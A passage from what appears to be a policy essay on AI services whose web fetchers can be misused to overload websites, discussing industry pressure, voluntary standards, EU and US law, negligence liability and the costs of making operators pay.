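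A delivery network such as Cloudflare or Fastly could put similar pressure on an AI company by slowing its fetcher on every customer's site until the company adds a limit. This is the block that costs $3 million in the model, and it would be a serious threat to a company whose fetcher needs access to millions of sites. A cloud host could also suspend an operator that ignores complaints, but this would probably work better on small customers than on the largest AI companies, which are among the hosts' most valuable customers.

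These companies have mixed motives, because many of them sell protection against denial-of-service attacks. Hiesgen and colleagues argue that this market, worth over $1.5 billion, has reduced the motivation to remove the causes of the attacks. Luckie and colleagues repeat an anecdote that the US government once planned to require source address validation from its cloud suppliers, but dropped the idea after cloud providers called it "too hard to implement".

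In 2021, protection companies and network operators also began a joint effort to trace forged packets to their source and get the networks there to filter them. Netscout reported 17% fewer reflected attacks in 2022 than in 2021 and credited this effort. The observatories that Hiesgen and colleagues compared also recorded declines, of varying size, but their data can't show that the tracing caused the declines.

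#### Common standards and defaults

An agreement among AI companies could set a maximum rate for each website, require fetchers to wait when an overloaded site asks them to, and name a contact for complaints. MANRS suggests that such rules should be mandatory for members and easy for outsiders to check. A pledge without published results may achieve very little. In 2012, a group convened by the US telecommunications regulator wrote a voluntary code against botnets. The regulator asked internet providers to say publicly whether they would follow it, but they refused, so nobody could tell whether it worked.

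For private agents, changing the default settings is more promising than seeking an agreement. Luckie and colleagues argue that most networks that still don't filter will probably start only if equipment makers turn filtering on by default, and they suggest that the US government could start by requiring this of its own suppliers. A government or large company could ask the same of agent developers, although volunteers who give their software away have no contract to lose.

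### What existing law covers

Zalewski expected the law to make crawler operators filter out attacks or pay the victims. It mostly hasn't, but two European laws come close to addressing the problem.

The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive sets security duties for mostly medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors. These include cloud services, content delivery networks and online search engines, but the directive doesn't name AI assistants, so it covers an AI company only if its service fits one of the listed descriptions. Covered organisations must take measures to prevent or minimise the impact of incidents on their users and on "other services", which could include the target of an attack. However, the directive defines an incident as an event that compromises a system or its data, so an operator whose fetcher worked as designed could argue that it had no incident. Regulators enforce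 the directive with fines, which don't compensate the target.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is a better fit. It applies to software and devices sold in the EU and requires them to minimise their negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices and networks. A commercial agent with no limit on its requests could plausibly violate that requirement. The act also requires secure default settings and a contact address for reporting flaws. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

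The act generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website, or free software that its developer doesn't commercialise. If a company sells an app, the act also covers the server functions that the app can't work without. It might therefore cover a fetcher when people use it through the company's phone app, but not when they use it through a browser.

American law gives targets less recourse. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer by sending it commands. This covers the attacker but not an agent or crawler operator who didn't know about the attack. Victims can sue under the act, but it expressly bars claims over negligently designed software.

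A target could instead sue for ordinary negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Under this test, an owner who leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss is negligent. The test is close to the second condition in the model. If a limit costs $200,000 and the expected harm is $1 million, the operator would fail the test by leaving out the limit.

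The target would first have to overcome several other obstacles. Courts often hesitate to make one party responsible for another's crime, and in many states a business can't recover purely financial losses, such as a day's missed sales, through a negligence claim. Luckie and colleagues add that the difficulty of tracing forged packets has protected internet providers, as has the presumption that a network isn't responsible for traffic that merely passes through it. An AI service would benefit less from both, because its address may be in the target's log and its fetcher opens a new connection rather than passing on the attacker's traffic.

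Proving harm is still difficult. When the US Federal Trade Commission sued the router maker D-Link over poorly secured devices, a judge rejected its claim of unfair practices because the agency had not shown harm to consumers. A small shop that was offline for ten minutes would have even less harm to show.

### The case against liability

Making operators pay for attacks carried out through their services would give them a direct reason to add limits, but small developers would bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Suppose that insurance, record-keeping and legal advice cost an operator at least $50,000 a year. That would be a hundredth of a cent per user for a company with 500 million users, and $10 per user for a developer with 5,000. A volunteer with no income from the software would probably stop publishing it. Large companies could then face less competition.

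A developer of free software also can't control what others do with it. If someone removes the limit from their copy and 10,000 people download that version, the original developer didn't cause the harm and can't stop it.

Liability might also make operators too cautious. An operator that pays for every overloaded site, but earns nothing extra when a user gets the right page, will tend to refuse doubtful requests. People who need rarely read pages would lose most. Operators would also have reason to keep detailed records of what each user asked for, to prove who was responsible.

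It isn't always clear that an AI service's operator should pay for the harm. A site may fail under the combined requests of several AI services, none of which would have overloaded it alone. Sometimes the site's owner could have prevented the failure more cheaply than the operators could, for example by caching rendered pages. Making operators pay for every failure would weaken the owner's reason to take such precautions.

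Most of these objections apply to a rule that makes every operator pay for every attack. They are weaker against a narrower rule under which a large operator is liable only if it receives a credible report of a flaw and fails to act within, say, 14 days. Volunteers would be exempt, and an operator that responds promptly would owe nothing for earlier attacks. The deadline would have to start when the report reaches the operator's published contact address, since otherwise the operator could avoid liability by leaving reports unread.

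Such a rule might have changed little in the ChatGPT case, because OpenAI disabled the function about two weeks after Flesch began reporting the flaw. The rule would matter more for a flaw that gets no press coverage. Companies would also have to sort real reports from a growing number of worthless ones, some written by AI agents.
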